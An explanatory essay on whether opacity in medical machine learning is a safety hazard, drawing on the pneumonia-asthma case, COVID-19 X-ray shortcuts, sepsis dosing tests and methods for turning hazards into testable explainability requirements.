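The checklist that Schnitzer and colleagues compiled includes lack of explainability alongside incorrect labels and data drift. Incorrect labels can teach a model to give wrong outputs, whereas a model that nobody can understand may be right every time. Many researchers nevertheless treat opacity as a danger, particularly in medicine. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017), a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, imagined a model trained on a million patients that scores 0.95 on test data, where 1 is perfect. He said it was not safe to use on real patients, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it.

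### The argument from opacity to harm

The argument behind that answer has four steps.

1. A model can give right answers for wrong reasons.
2. Tests on data from the same source as the training data can miss this.
3. People who cannot see a model's reasons cannot correct the bad ones.
4. Opacity therefore leaves hazards uncontrolled.

Models can be right for the wrong reasons because training favours any pattern that predicts the answers in its data, and some of those patterns are shortcuts. Whether tests reveal a shortcut depends on where developers get their test data. They often set aside some of their own records, and a shortcut that works in the rest will usually work in those too. It is more doubtful that people must follow a model's computation to correct it, since they can sometimes tell from its outputs that something is wrong, and even what is wrong.

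### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks outscored logistic regression, 0.86 to 0.77. The project team still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

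The reason came from a different model, a program that learned explicit rules from the data. It had produced the rule that patients with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. But a hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that had kept these patients alive.

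A test on held-out records would not have revealed the problem. The asthma patients in those records had received intensive care and mostly survived, so a prediction of low risk would have counted as accurate. Testing at another hospital would not have helped either if its doctors treated asthma the same way. The decision to admit someone depends on how that person would fare without treatment, but the records show how patients fare with it.

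The fault was found because people could read the rule and doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana and colleagues infer that the neural networks, which nobody had explained, must have learned the same pattern. This is plausible because logistic regression learned it too. A developer could have checked by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions. The check doesn't require seeing inside the network, but someone has to suspect a problem with asthma first.

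The team also knew how to repair the networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but rejected them because it could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. With logistic regression, the team could look at every weight and change the one for asthma.

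Caruana and colleagues later returned to another of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They fitted a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input and from a few pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to log odds, and β₀ is a baseline. A doctor can view each f as a graph. The model had 46 inputs and used 10 pairs of them, which makes 56 graphs. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846).

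The new model learned the asthma pattern again, and an expert could delete it by setting one graph to zero. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Caruana and colleagues suspect this is because these patients, like those with asthma, receive earlier and more aggressive care. The original project had not noticed either pattern. These two patterns support the argument from opacity better than the asthma rule does, because readers found them without looking for them. They also discovered from the heart rate graph that the dataset contained no values between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently coded every normal heart rate as zero.

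### COVID-19 detectors and the markings on X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built detectors in the same way to find out what such detectors relied on. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis, even if it had nothing to do with disease.

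The detectors performed well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better, and counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it didn't help either. Detectors they trained on the Spanish images also did badly elsewhere, even though those images all came from one region.

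The outside test showed that something was wrong, and saliency maps suggested what it was. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted regions that radiologists do not routinely check for signs of COVID-19, including the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also frequently added or removed side markers.

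To test whether the detectors used the markers, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the markers on the negative image, and none did on the positive image. This experiment is stronger evidence than the saliency maps because the researchers changed one feature and measured the result.

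In this case, outside testing exposed the fault and explanation helped to locate it. But outside testing can miss a shortcut that works in both datasets. Patients were positioned differently in the positive and negative images of both the first dataset and the Spanish one, so a detector trained on either could rely on position and still do well when tested on the other. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from genuine signs of disease, and that an outside test alone may not be enough.

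Explanations can also miss problems. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, notes that groups who developed COVID-19 detectors had published only one to three saliency maps each, which were unlikely to reveal such errors. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes an experiment by Bassi and Attux in which the heat maps highlighted the areas radiologists considered important, but the results still showed bias from the database.

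Investigators have found other shortcuts without explaining the model. DeGrave describes detectors for a collapsed lung that relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Researchers discovered this by comparing results across patient groups. A skin cancer detector approved for sale in Europe relied partly on the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin. Researchers discovered this by comparing its outputs before and after they applied the ink.

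People can therefore sometimes correct a model's reasons without seeing them. Once they suspect a particular shortcut, they can often test for it without looking inside the model. But an opaque model gives them fewer clues that a shortcut exists.

### What users, investigators and patients lose

The asthma and COVID-19 cases both concern faults that developers fail to detect. Opacity can also leave users unable to judge an output, investigators unable to explain an incident, and affected people unable to contest a decision. A measure that compensates for one of these problems may not help with the others.

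A system in Copenhagen illustrates the user's difficulty. It analyses emergency calls and alerts dispatchers to cardiac arrests, so that they can tell callers to start chest compressions. *To explain or not to explain* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that dispatchers alone recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests. On past calls, the system recognised more of them, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately.

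The alert did not show which part of the conversation had triggered it or how confident the system was. Amann and colleagues think dispatchers found alerts hard to judge as a result and probably trusted their own judgement instead. They also mention the system's many false alarms, which could have had the same effect even if each alert had come with a reason. The trial did not compare alerts with and without explanations, so its results cannot separate the effect of missing explanations from that of false alarms.

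Opacity hinders investigators after something has gone wrong. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* gives the example of a model that labels a picture of a dog as a wolf. An engineer can examine the training data and the code, but cannot interpret the thousands of weights and billions of calculations that produced the label, so the investigation remains incomplete. But an engineer who still has the picture and the exact version of the model can alter the background, run the model again and see whether the label changes. In the ventilator example, the hospital could not have run such a test even with an interpretable model, because its computers had not stored the inputs.

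A person affected by a decision may need less technical detail, but needs it for a different purpose, which is to contest the decision if it seems wrong. Suppose a hospital sends a woman with asthma and pneumonia home because a model rates her risk as low. If she learns that her asthma lowered the score, she or her doctor can object that it should have raised it. Learning only that the model is accurate for most patients would give her nothing specific to object to. She could still ask another doctor to examine her, which might overturn the decision without any explanation of the model. Separately, some laws give people a right to an explanation.

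### The case for reliability without explanation

Several philosophers reject the demand for explanations, at least as a general condition for using a model. According to London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, fully justifying a recommendation would require the system, or the expert who relies on it, to show how the recommendation rests on causal relationships and the principles of the field. Much of medicine cannot meet that standard. London observes that the ability to intervene effectively often "precedes our ability to understand why interventions work" (quoted in Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*).

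Doctors prescribed aspirin before they knew exactly how it worked. Citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone could explain why, and they would have died if treatment had waited for a mechanism. *The Allure of Simplicity* groups London with Durán and Jongsma (2021) under the name "reliabilism" and describes their reasoning as an argument from consistency: people should judge machine learning models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, so a good trial should be enough for a model if it is enough for a drug.

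Reliabilists can add that explaining an opaque model may not solve the problem. Pierce and colleagues report Durán and Jongsma's objection that a method for making a model's workings visible is itself an algorithm, so the question becomes whether to trust the method. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises a similar point by Babic and colleagues, that a post hoc explanation only approximates the opaque model, which still makes the decisions.

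Refusing an opaque model can also make predictions less accurate. The pneumonia team chose logistic regression, which scored 0.77 on a dataset where the networks scored 0.86, and this would have meant worse predictions for some patients. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a well-made interpretable model can often avoid this loss of accuracy. Where it can't, someone has to weigh the known errors of the interpretable model against the suspected errors of the opaque one.

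The comparison with drugs is persuasive, but most developers lack the evidence it requires. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas a test on stored records measures how well a model agrees with what happened to patients under past treatment. A model that has learned the asthma rule does well on such a test. One person interviewed for *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* would trust an AI system as they would a new heart drug, given a good randomised trial. The Copenhagen system did not meet that standard, because it was accurate but had not been shown to help. The pneumonia team planned a clinical trial and rejected the networks because faults that nobody had found could have harmed patients in the trial.

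Evidence of accuracy also depends on knowing what the model predicts. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The models used 44 definitions of the condition, and most left out urine output, the most informative criterion in the standard definition. A doctor who receives a warning from one of these models may not know which condition it refers to, however accurate the model is. Pierce and colleagues conclude that accuracy is usually enough to justify treating a current patient if the terms are clear, and that causal explanations are mainly useful for improving the care of future patients.

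### Testing the AI Clinician for four hazards

A team can also look for particular hazards in a system's behaviour without explaining the system. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this with the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. It learned from the intensive-care records in MIMIC-III by reinforcement learning, which favours actions that lead to a reward. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission.

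Experts do not agree on the correct doses, so Festor and colleagues could not test the system against a specification. They followed the AMLAS process, using expert opinion and published research to define four decisions that would probably be dangerous for patients with certain readings. They then counted how often clinicians had made each decision for such patients.

| Hazardous decision | Patient's readings | How often clinicians made it |
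|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Low blood pressure | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor | High blood pressure | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid | Normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

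Festor and colleagues compared these decisions with the AI Clinician's recommendations for the same patients. They repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds because doctors disagree about where low or high blood pressure begins. The AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous recommendations in three of the four scenarios. The exception was the rarest scenario, withholding fluid from patients with low pressure in both places.

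They then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, for each hazardous decision. Clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions in 984,269 data points, according to the paper's text. (The counts in the table add up to 1,000 more, perhaps partly because some decisions fit two scenarios.) The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 hazardous decisions and the retrained version 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

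The retraining did not obviously make the system worse at its main task. Festor and colleagues estimated an average reward of 99.5 for the original system's treatment decisions, 90 for the retrained system's and 0 for the clinicians'. Some reduction was inevitable because the new reward includes the penalties. The estimates come from old records of patients whose treatment did not follow the system's advice, and the study did not assess whether patients would have fared better.

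Festor and colleagues used SHAP, the only explanation method in their study, to identify which patients were most likely to receive a hazardous decision from a clinician. They did not apply it to the AI Clinician. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, so some may have tolerated it deliberately. Clinicians may also have had good reasons to raise blood pressure in patients with certain brain haemorrhages. Explaining the clinicians' behaviour therefore cast some doubt on the test's labels for hazardous decisions.

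The study partly supports the reliabilist position, because it shows that a team can name a hazard, measure how often a system contributes to it, and reduce that number without following the system's reasoning. But the retrained version still recommended almost 19,000 decisions that its developers considered dangerous. The developers cannot tell from this count whether the penalty was too small, whether the system could not distinguish those patients from others, or whether the recommendations were sometimes right. They would need to know which before deciding what to change.

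### Conditions that the tests leave out

Festor and colleagues name several hazards they did not test for, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. A team could add a test for each of these. The harder objection to relying on tests is that a team cannot write one for a hazard nobody has thought of, such as the imagined pregnancy rule.

The number of possible patients makes this objection serious. If all 46 inputs to the pneumonia model were yes-or-no facts, they would allow about 70 trillion combinations, but the test set contained only 4,352 patients. Most of these combinations never occur in real people, but a hospital may see a rare one that was never tested. The model's 56 graphs show a doctor how asthma affects the prediction for every possible patient. They also show where the model had no data to learn from, as with heart rates between 40 and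 120.

This advantage shrinks as models grow. Caruana and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, their paper describes only the six terms that added most to the risk. A dangerous pattern among the other terms could go unnoticed, even though each term is readable. The reader also has to recognise a pattern as wrong. Doctors were suspicious of the asthma rule because they knew about asthma, but they might have accepted an equally misleading rule about an obscure blood test.

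Another reply to the comparison with aspirin, which Pierce and colleagues endorse, is that many algorithms change as they receive new data, whereas aspirin works the same way from year to year. Developers can partly answer this by keeping the model unchanged between releases and testing each new version, but they cannot hold hospital practice constant. If doctors began to send patients with asthma home on a model's advice, those patients would no longer receive the intensive care that made the prediction accurate. The model would become less reliable because people were using it, and evidence from before its introduction would not have shown this.

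### Hazard, cause or weakness in controls

Opacity is not a system hazard under the definition used here. If a neural network and a short list of rules gave the same ventilator advice for every patient, and clinicians responded to both in the same way, the same patients would have their breathing tubes removed too early. Replacing the network with the rules would protect patients only after someone read the rules and found a mistake.

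Opacity did not cause the asthma fault either. The rule-learning program and logistic regression were both readable, yet both learned the pattern from the same records. The hazard came from using records of treated patients to decide who needed treatment. Because these models were readable, people could find the pattern and remove it. In such cases opacity is best described as a weakness in controls, because it makes expert review less likely to find a fault and leaves developers unsure whether a repair is complete.

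How serious the weakness is depends on the other controls. Even without an explanation, developers can find out whether the ventilator adviser performs worse for patients with a rare muscle disease by testing it on enough of those patients. But expert review may be the only control that could catch a shortcut nobody suspects before it harms a patient.

The Copenhagen system may be an exception. Dispatchers may have ignored correct alerts because they could not tell what had triggered them. If so, opacity was one cause of the hazard, which is a person in cardiac arrest not receiving chest compressions. However, the false alarms explain the dispatchers' behavior equally well.

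"The model is opaque" is a poor entry for a hazard list because it does not identify a harm, and a team could close it by adding any explanation, even one that nobody uses. The team would do better to record, beside each hazard cause, which controls require someone to understand the model and which do not.

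## How to match a hazard to an explanation

A team with a finished hazard list knows what could go wrong but still has to work out who needs to understand what in order to prevent it. Starting from the hazard shows the team whether anyone could use an explanation to prevent harm, though it takes longer than choosing an explanation method first, such as SHAP, and putting its output wherever there is room on the screen.

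### Five questions for each item

For each item on the list, the team answers five questions.

1. Which cause should the explanation expose?
2. Who can act on that cause?
3. What must that person know in order to act?
4. When must they know it?
5. Which explanation, if any, supplies that knowledge?

Item C in the ventilator example is a shortcut peculiar to one hospital. The suspected cause is that the model relies on the ventilator mode, which staff at that hospital change once they have decided to extubate. Only a developer can act on this, because a bedside clinician cannot retrain the model. The developer must know whether the score changes when only the mode changes, and whether other hospitals use the modes differently. They need both facts before release, while they can still change the training data.

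The developer could use a global feature attribution to find suspect inputs, then switch the ventilator mode in many stored records and measure how much the scores change. An explanation of one patient's score would not be enough. No explanation of the model can show how other hospitals use the modes, so the developer has to ask their staff.

Sometimes no explanation would change what anyone does, and the team needs another measure to control the hazard. Jia and colleagues give the example of an online service that asks patients about their symptoms and decides how urgently they need care. Certain words should trigger an emergency response immediately, whatever question the model would have selected next, and this safeguard works even if nobody understands the model.

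### The six items of the ventilator example

The table gives illustrative answers for items A to F, which the earlier analysis derived from losses, guidewords and a loss scenario.

| Item | Recipient and time | Question | Explanation | Control it supports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Staff remove the tube too early | Bedside staff, in the minutes after removal | Is the patient getting enough oxygen? | None: an alarm is enough | Prompt reintubation | Why the advice was wrong |
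| B. Staff remove the tube too late | Clinician, at each review of the patient | Which readings keep the score above 0.5? | Local feature attribution or a counterfactual | A new examination or breathing trial | Whether changing a reading would make the patient ready |
| C. The model uses a shortcut peculiar to one hospital | Developer, before release | Does the score depend on how one hospital uses the ventilator modes? | Global feature attribution, then a test that changes only the mode | Removing the input, or retraining on records from more hospitals | That the model has no other shortcuts |
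| D. The model is worse for a rare patient group | Developer, before training and again before release | Which patients are missing, and which training cases lead to errors? | Data documentation and influential examples | Collecting more records, or withholding advice for that group | How the model would perform for patients missing from the data |
| E. A clinician follows wrong advice unchecked | Clinician, before acting | Do the readings behind this advice match the patient? | A short local feature attribution | The clinician's own check | Whether the clinician has looked, or whether the advice is right |
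| F. Nobody can reconstruct a past output | Investigator, after an incident | What did the adviser receive, and what would have changed its output? | Stored inputs and model version, then attribution and counterfactuals | Correcting the cause before it harms another patient | Whether a different score would have changed the clinician's decision |

Item A is better handled by a blood oxygen alarm than by an explanation. Once the tube is out and the patient is struggling, staff need to know that blood oxygen is falling. They can find out later why the adviser was wrong. The alarm also works when nobody listed the cause. It does not stop staff from removing the tube too early, but it limits the harm.

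The explanation for item E is the least dependable in the table because the clinician in that scenario has stopped checking the advice and may not check the explanation either. A hard limit may work better, such as software that withholds a "ready" result until the clinician has entered their own examination findings. A hurried clinician could still enter findings without examining the patient, so the hospital might use the limit and the explanation together.

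For item D, the developer should first measure the error rate among patients with the rare disease. Influential examples can then help locate the cause of the errors. If the records contain too few of these patients to measure the error rate, explaining the model will not make up for the missing data, and the safest control is to withhold advice for that group.

### How the methods worked on the real ventilator model

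Jia and colleagues assigned explanation methods to each stage of development, then tried several of them on their network.

**Data preparation.** Most explanation methods need a trained model, but prototypes can summarise a large dataset before training begins. Jia and colleagues cite research in which models trained on well-chosen prototypes outperformed models trained on the whole dataset or random samples. They did not try prototypes on the ventilator data. Prototypes are weak for item D because a set of typical patients may include nobody from a rare group. Jia and colleagues also want developers to explain how they know that the data are correctly formatted, complete, accurate, relevant and balanced. They think this can matter at least as much as explaining the model.

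**Choice of algorithm.** At this stage, developers weigh accuracy against interpretability. Besides the models already compared, Jia and colleagues tried a support vector machine (a standard classifier) and a simpler neural network, which scored 0.826 and 0.784, both well below the convolutional network.

Influential examples were the most useful type of explanation for the training stage. Jia and colleagues were unsure whether to include patients who had needed reintubation within 48 hours, so they trained one network with them and one without. Overall accuracy hardly differed. They then randomly picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the failed extubations correctly predicted that the patient needed continued ventilation, while the other predicted that the patient was ready for extubation.

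To find out why, they ranked the training cases as described earlier, and three of the fifteen most harmful were failed extubations. Of the most influential failed extubations, more worsened the prediction than improved it. They therefore left these patients out of the training data.

This is a good example of an explanation leading to a design change that the overall accuracy figures would not have prompted. But the evidence comes from one patient, selected because the networks disagreed. Three cases out of fifteen are also significant only if failed extubations made up much less than a fifth of the training data, and Jia and colleagues do not give the proportion. They could have tested the decision more directly by comparing how often each network wrongly advised extubation across all test patients.

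They also recommend adversarial examples at this stage, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Developers can add them to the training data to make the model more robust. Jia and colleagues did not use them because such examples are hard to generate for tables of patient readings.

**Validation.** Feature attribution helped clinicians judge whether the model relied on medically sensible factors. Jia and colleagues compared the feature ranking with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators. Its first entry is that the patient should be cooperative and free of pain, which fits the model's heavy reliance on sedation level. Jia and colleagues prefer attribution to extracted rules here, partly because clinicians agree more easily on which factors matter than on exact rules. They also cite evidence that a clinician may distrust a rule even if it is correct for every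 test case.

This check can miss a shortcut that looks medically sensible. Ventilator mode ranked third, and Jia and colleagues regard this as reasonable because some modes do not suit patients who breathe for themselves. They are right, but the model would also rank the mode highly for item C. A clinician who looked only at the ranking could approve a model that had learned one hospital's habits.

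Jia and colleagues used counterfactuals to test whether the model was robust, which here includes not relying too heavily on one input. They generated two for the 78-year-old woman besides the one already described. One changed nine inputs and lowered her score to 0.17, and the other changed five and lowered it to 0.36. All three changed the ventilator mode, lowered the same pressure setting and added a successful breathing trial.

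Jia and colleagues conclude that the prediction was robust for this patient because at least five inputs had to change to alter it. Their examples show that five changes can be enough, but fewer might also have worked. The software that generated the examples also looks for varied and plausible ones, so it may have missed one with fewer changes. A developer concerned about item C could change only the ventilator mode and run the model again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is not enough to demonstrate robustness, and they advise developers to generate new explanations whenever they update the model.

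Clinicians on a ward could use local feature attributions and counterfactuals to decide whether to act on a prediction. A counterfactual would draw their attention to relevant readings and leave the treatment plan to them. Prototypes might also help, but researchers have often tested them on lay people, so their value to clinicians is uncertain.

Jia and colleagues assembled the results into part of a safety case. The main claim, that the model meets the requirement for timely extubation, rests on further claims about the data, the choice of algorithm, the training and the validation. Influential examples support the claim about training, while feature attribution and counterfactuals support the claims about validation. There is no evidence yet for the claim about data quality or the claim that the software is correctly built. For the software, Jia and colleagues recommend established engineering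 methods, such as analysing the code for faults, and see no role for explanations.

### Mappings that start from people, costs and rights

The five questions begin with a cause of harm, so they can leave out people who need an explanation for another reason. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, start from the people instead and list eight groups: those who receive a prediction, end users, expert users, regulators, service providers, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers. They also list six purposes: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement.

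A group's purpose helps determine when it needs an explanation, as well as the explanation's scope. A regulator who has to approve a system needs an explanation before release, while a patient who wants to challenge a decision needs one afterwards. Neither appears in the ventilator table, so the team could use this mapping to look for missing rows. The mapping is less helpful for choosing what to explain, because "confidence" covers cases that require different facts. A clinician who wants confidence in a prediction needs different facts depending on whether the hazard is a faulty sensor or a shortcut. McDermid and colleagues based the purposes on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and call for empirical work to confirm them.

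McDermid and colleagues illustrate a regulator's needs with two neural networks trained on 1,839 admissions from the same intensive-care database. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%, so a regulator with only those figures would have had little reason to prefer either. But DeepLIFT gave age and gender almost no importance in the first network and more in the second. The first network also relied more on factors that clinicians normally consider. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is fairer, because models that ignore protected characteristics can still be biased. The DeepLIFT results give the regulator a reason to run further tests, which are the only way to find out how each network performs for men and women.

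*Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) presents a three-step method for deciding how much explanation is worth providing. A team using it first describes the context: the audience, the possible harm, the law and the operational need. The team then reviews the available tools, and finally chooses global and local explanations whose benefits exceed their costs. Explaining a music recommendation has little benefit, while explaining a self-driving car's image recognition could reveal the cause of a crash.

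They identify seven kinds of cost:

- designing explanations for each application
- lower accuracy
- storing records of individual decisions
- disclosing trade secrets
- helping people to manipulate the system
- creating precedents that limit later decisions
- delaying release

The drawbacks of storing records matter most for item F. An investigator needs the 25 inputs behind each score, but privacy principles generally require organisations to delete personal data as soon as they can. The hospital therefore has to decide how long an investigator might need the records. Beaudouin and colleagues do not put figures on the drawbacks or benefits, so the hospital can use their rule to identify what to weigh, but not to calculate how long to keep the records.

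Patients and their families may need information that analysing the model can't provide. *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, produced this guidance with the Alan Turing Institute. The table applies the six types to a patient whose breathing tube staff removed too early.

| Type of explanation | What the patient's family might ask |
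|---|---|
| Rationale | Why did the adviser report that he was ready? |
| Responsibility | Who manages the adviser, and who can review the decision? |
| Data | Which of his readings did it use, and were they correct? |
| Fairness | Did it treat him as it would treat similar patients? |
| Safety and performance | How accurate is it, and how did the hospital test it? |
| Impact | Had anyone considered what a wrong result could do to him? |

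Feature attribution and counterfactuals mainly help answer the first question. A counterfactual can also help answer the fairness question, for example by showing whether the output would have differed for a patient of another ethnicity. The hospital has to answer most of the other questions from its own records. The guidance also separates explanations of a particular outcome from explanations of the process, such as how the organisation designed and governed the system. It is written for organisations that must justify decisions to the people affected, so it would do little to help a developer find a shortcut.

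A team can also start from the safety case and ask which claims depend on interpretability. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides an argument pattern for this, which is a standard form of argument that a team completes for its own system. Ward's related guidance, *Interpretability requirements*, sets out what to explain, when and to whom. The things to explain include the learning algorithm, the logic of the whole system, the model and its individual decisions.

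Ward points out that projects can need interpretability for different reasons. In one project, developers may have to explain accidents for legal reasons. In another, no accident may be tolerable, so developers need to predict how the model will behave. The ventilator team has both needs, because item F requires an account of a past output and item C requires a prediction about a hospital that has not yet used the model. The same explanation may not meet both needs. For example, a complete record of one patient's case could satisfy an investigator but provide very little information about patients elsewhere.

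### Interpretable models and Rudin's argument

The ISO/IEC ranking treats safe design as the strongest control and information for users as the weakest, but a requirement can obscure this difference by allowing either. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a safety constraint requires a system either not to produce faulty information or to warn the user when it does. A team could satisfy this constraint with a warning, although preventing the fault would be a stronger control.

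Choosing an interpretable model changes the design, while explaining an opaque model's output only informs the clinician. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. According to Jia and colleagues, she argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that was completely faithful to the model could replace it, and a less faithful one will sometimes mislead its reader. An interpretable model avoids this problem because readers follow the model itself.

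But the interpretable model may be less accurate, and wrong predictions also harm patients, so McDermid and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off. The ventilator results seem to support them, since the convolutional network clearly outscored both interpretable models.

However, Jia and colleagues did not report a score for the kind of additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, which beat a random forest and remained readable. Rudin's claim is about well-made interpretable models, so a comparison with logistic regression and a decision tree does not fully test it. For item A, what matters is how many patients each model would wrongly classify as ready at the threshold of 0.5, and the scores do not show this.

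Another objection to Rudin is that an inexact explanation can still be useful. McDermid and colleagues compare explanation methods to scientific models, which approximate the world. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is not literally true but is true enough for the decision being made. They want anyone who relies on one to justify it. This objection answers Rudin only if someone has checked that the explanation is accurate enough for the decision it supports. For example, a ranking of inputs may be accurate enough to help a developer choose what to test, but too inaccurate to reassure a clinician about a particular patient.

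The timing of an explanation also affects the choice. McDermid and colleagues doubt that a driver could use an explanation while an automated car is moving, but they suggest that a more powerful opaque model may be justifiable there if investigators can explain its behaviour after an incident. DeepLIFT is much too slow for a driver but fast enough for an investigator, since it took one or two minutes to produce the ventilator rankings on a modest computer.

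Choosing an interpretable model becomes a strong control when a qualified person reads the model and has the authority to change it. Readability alone does not make the model safe, since the readable pneumonia models contained the dangerous asthma pattern until someone removed it. A post hoc explanation can lead to the same kind of change, as when Jia and colleagues excluded the failed extubations.

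The most defensible policy is to start with the best interpretable model the team can build, and use an opaque one only if it prevents more harm in tests that measure the listed hazards. Higher overall accuracy is not enough, because the gain may come from patients for whom either answer would have been safe.

### From a table row to a testable requirement

The table records what each person needs to understand, but a developer cannot build or test "the clinician understands the advice". An explainability requirement is a testable statement of who must be able to understand what, when, and for what purpose.

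Practitioners find explainability requirements hard to write. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) describes a study at the vehicle manufacturer Daimler Truck in which participants tried three ways of recording them. When they wrote structured sentences, they were unsure how to make the requirements measurable and often mixed explainability with fairness or accountability. Diagrams of how people use the system left out important needs. Diagrams of competing goals showed the trade-offs, but participants found these diagrams complex.

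*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) offers a general template in which a system must be explainable to a target group, in a context, with respect to a particular thing. Filling in the template prevents some omissions but does not define what would count as success.

In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) give more detailed advice. They reviewed published research, interviewed three developers and surveyed 20 practitioners, then selected ten properties of a well-worded requirement. It should be unambiguous, clear, understandable, verifiable, readable, structured, objective and complete, use defined terms, and cover only one thing. A complete requirement includes the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome.

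They built these properties into a tool that uses a language model to draft and check requirements. Six practitioners took an average of 1 minute 51 seconds to write a requirement by hand and 1 minute 25 seconds with the tool. All six did the manual tasks first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Eighteen developers then rated the quality of the requirements, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods.

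One of the worst-rated requirements from the tool asked a mathematics app to "provide in-app explanations to make the user interface [...] easier to understand". It suggested tooltips and clear error messages, but did not say which part of the interface was confusing, when an explanation should appear or how anyone could test it. Before rewriting it, a team has to find out what users do not understand. Suppose that pupils cannot tell why the app has rejected an answer. The requirement could then read:

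> When a pupil submits a wrong answer, the app identifies the first incorrect line of the pupil's working. It does this correctly in at least 95 of 100 prepared examples.

The new version is narrower, so the team may need several others to cover the rest of the interface. But a developer can build it, and a tester can tell whether it works.

Asking users what they want explained is an unreliable way to start. Obaidi and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality", in which people say they want an explanation because they do not think of its disadvantages. Their guideline also leaves out the correctness of a requirement, because a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether the requirement meets a real need. A row from a hazard table helps with both problems because it links the explanation to a harm and to a person who can prevent that harm.

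For item E, a first draft might say, "The adviser's recommendations shall be explainable to clinicians." The team could replace it with three requirements:

1. **Display.** When the advice for a patient changes from "continue" to "ready", the bedside screen shows the three readings that most influenced the new score, and the time of each reading, within two seconds.
2. **Faithfulness.** In at least 95% of 1,000 stored records, replacing the first reading on the screen with its reference value changes the score more than replacing any reading that the screen leaves out.
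3. **Understanding.** At least 18 of 20 intensive-care clinicians who have not seen the test records find three or more of four planted errors in the displayed readings, taking no more than one minute per record.

The figures are invented, and a real team would have to justify its own based on the severity of the hazard. The requirements are separate because the adviser could meet one and fail another. For example, the screen could promptly show three readings that had little influence on the score, or show the right readings in a form that clinicians misread.

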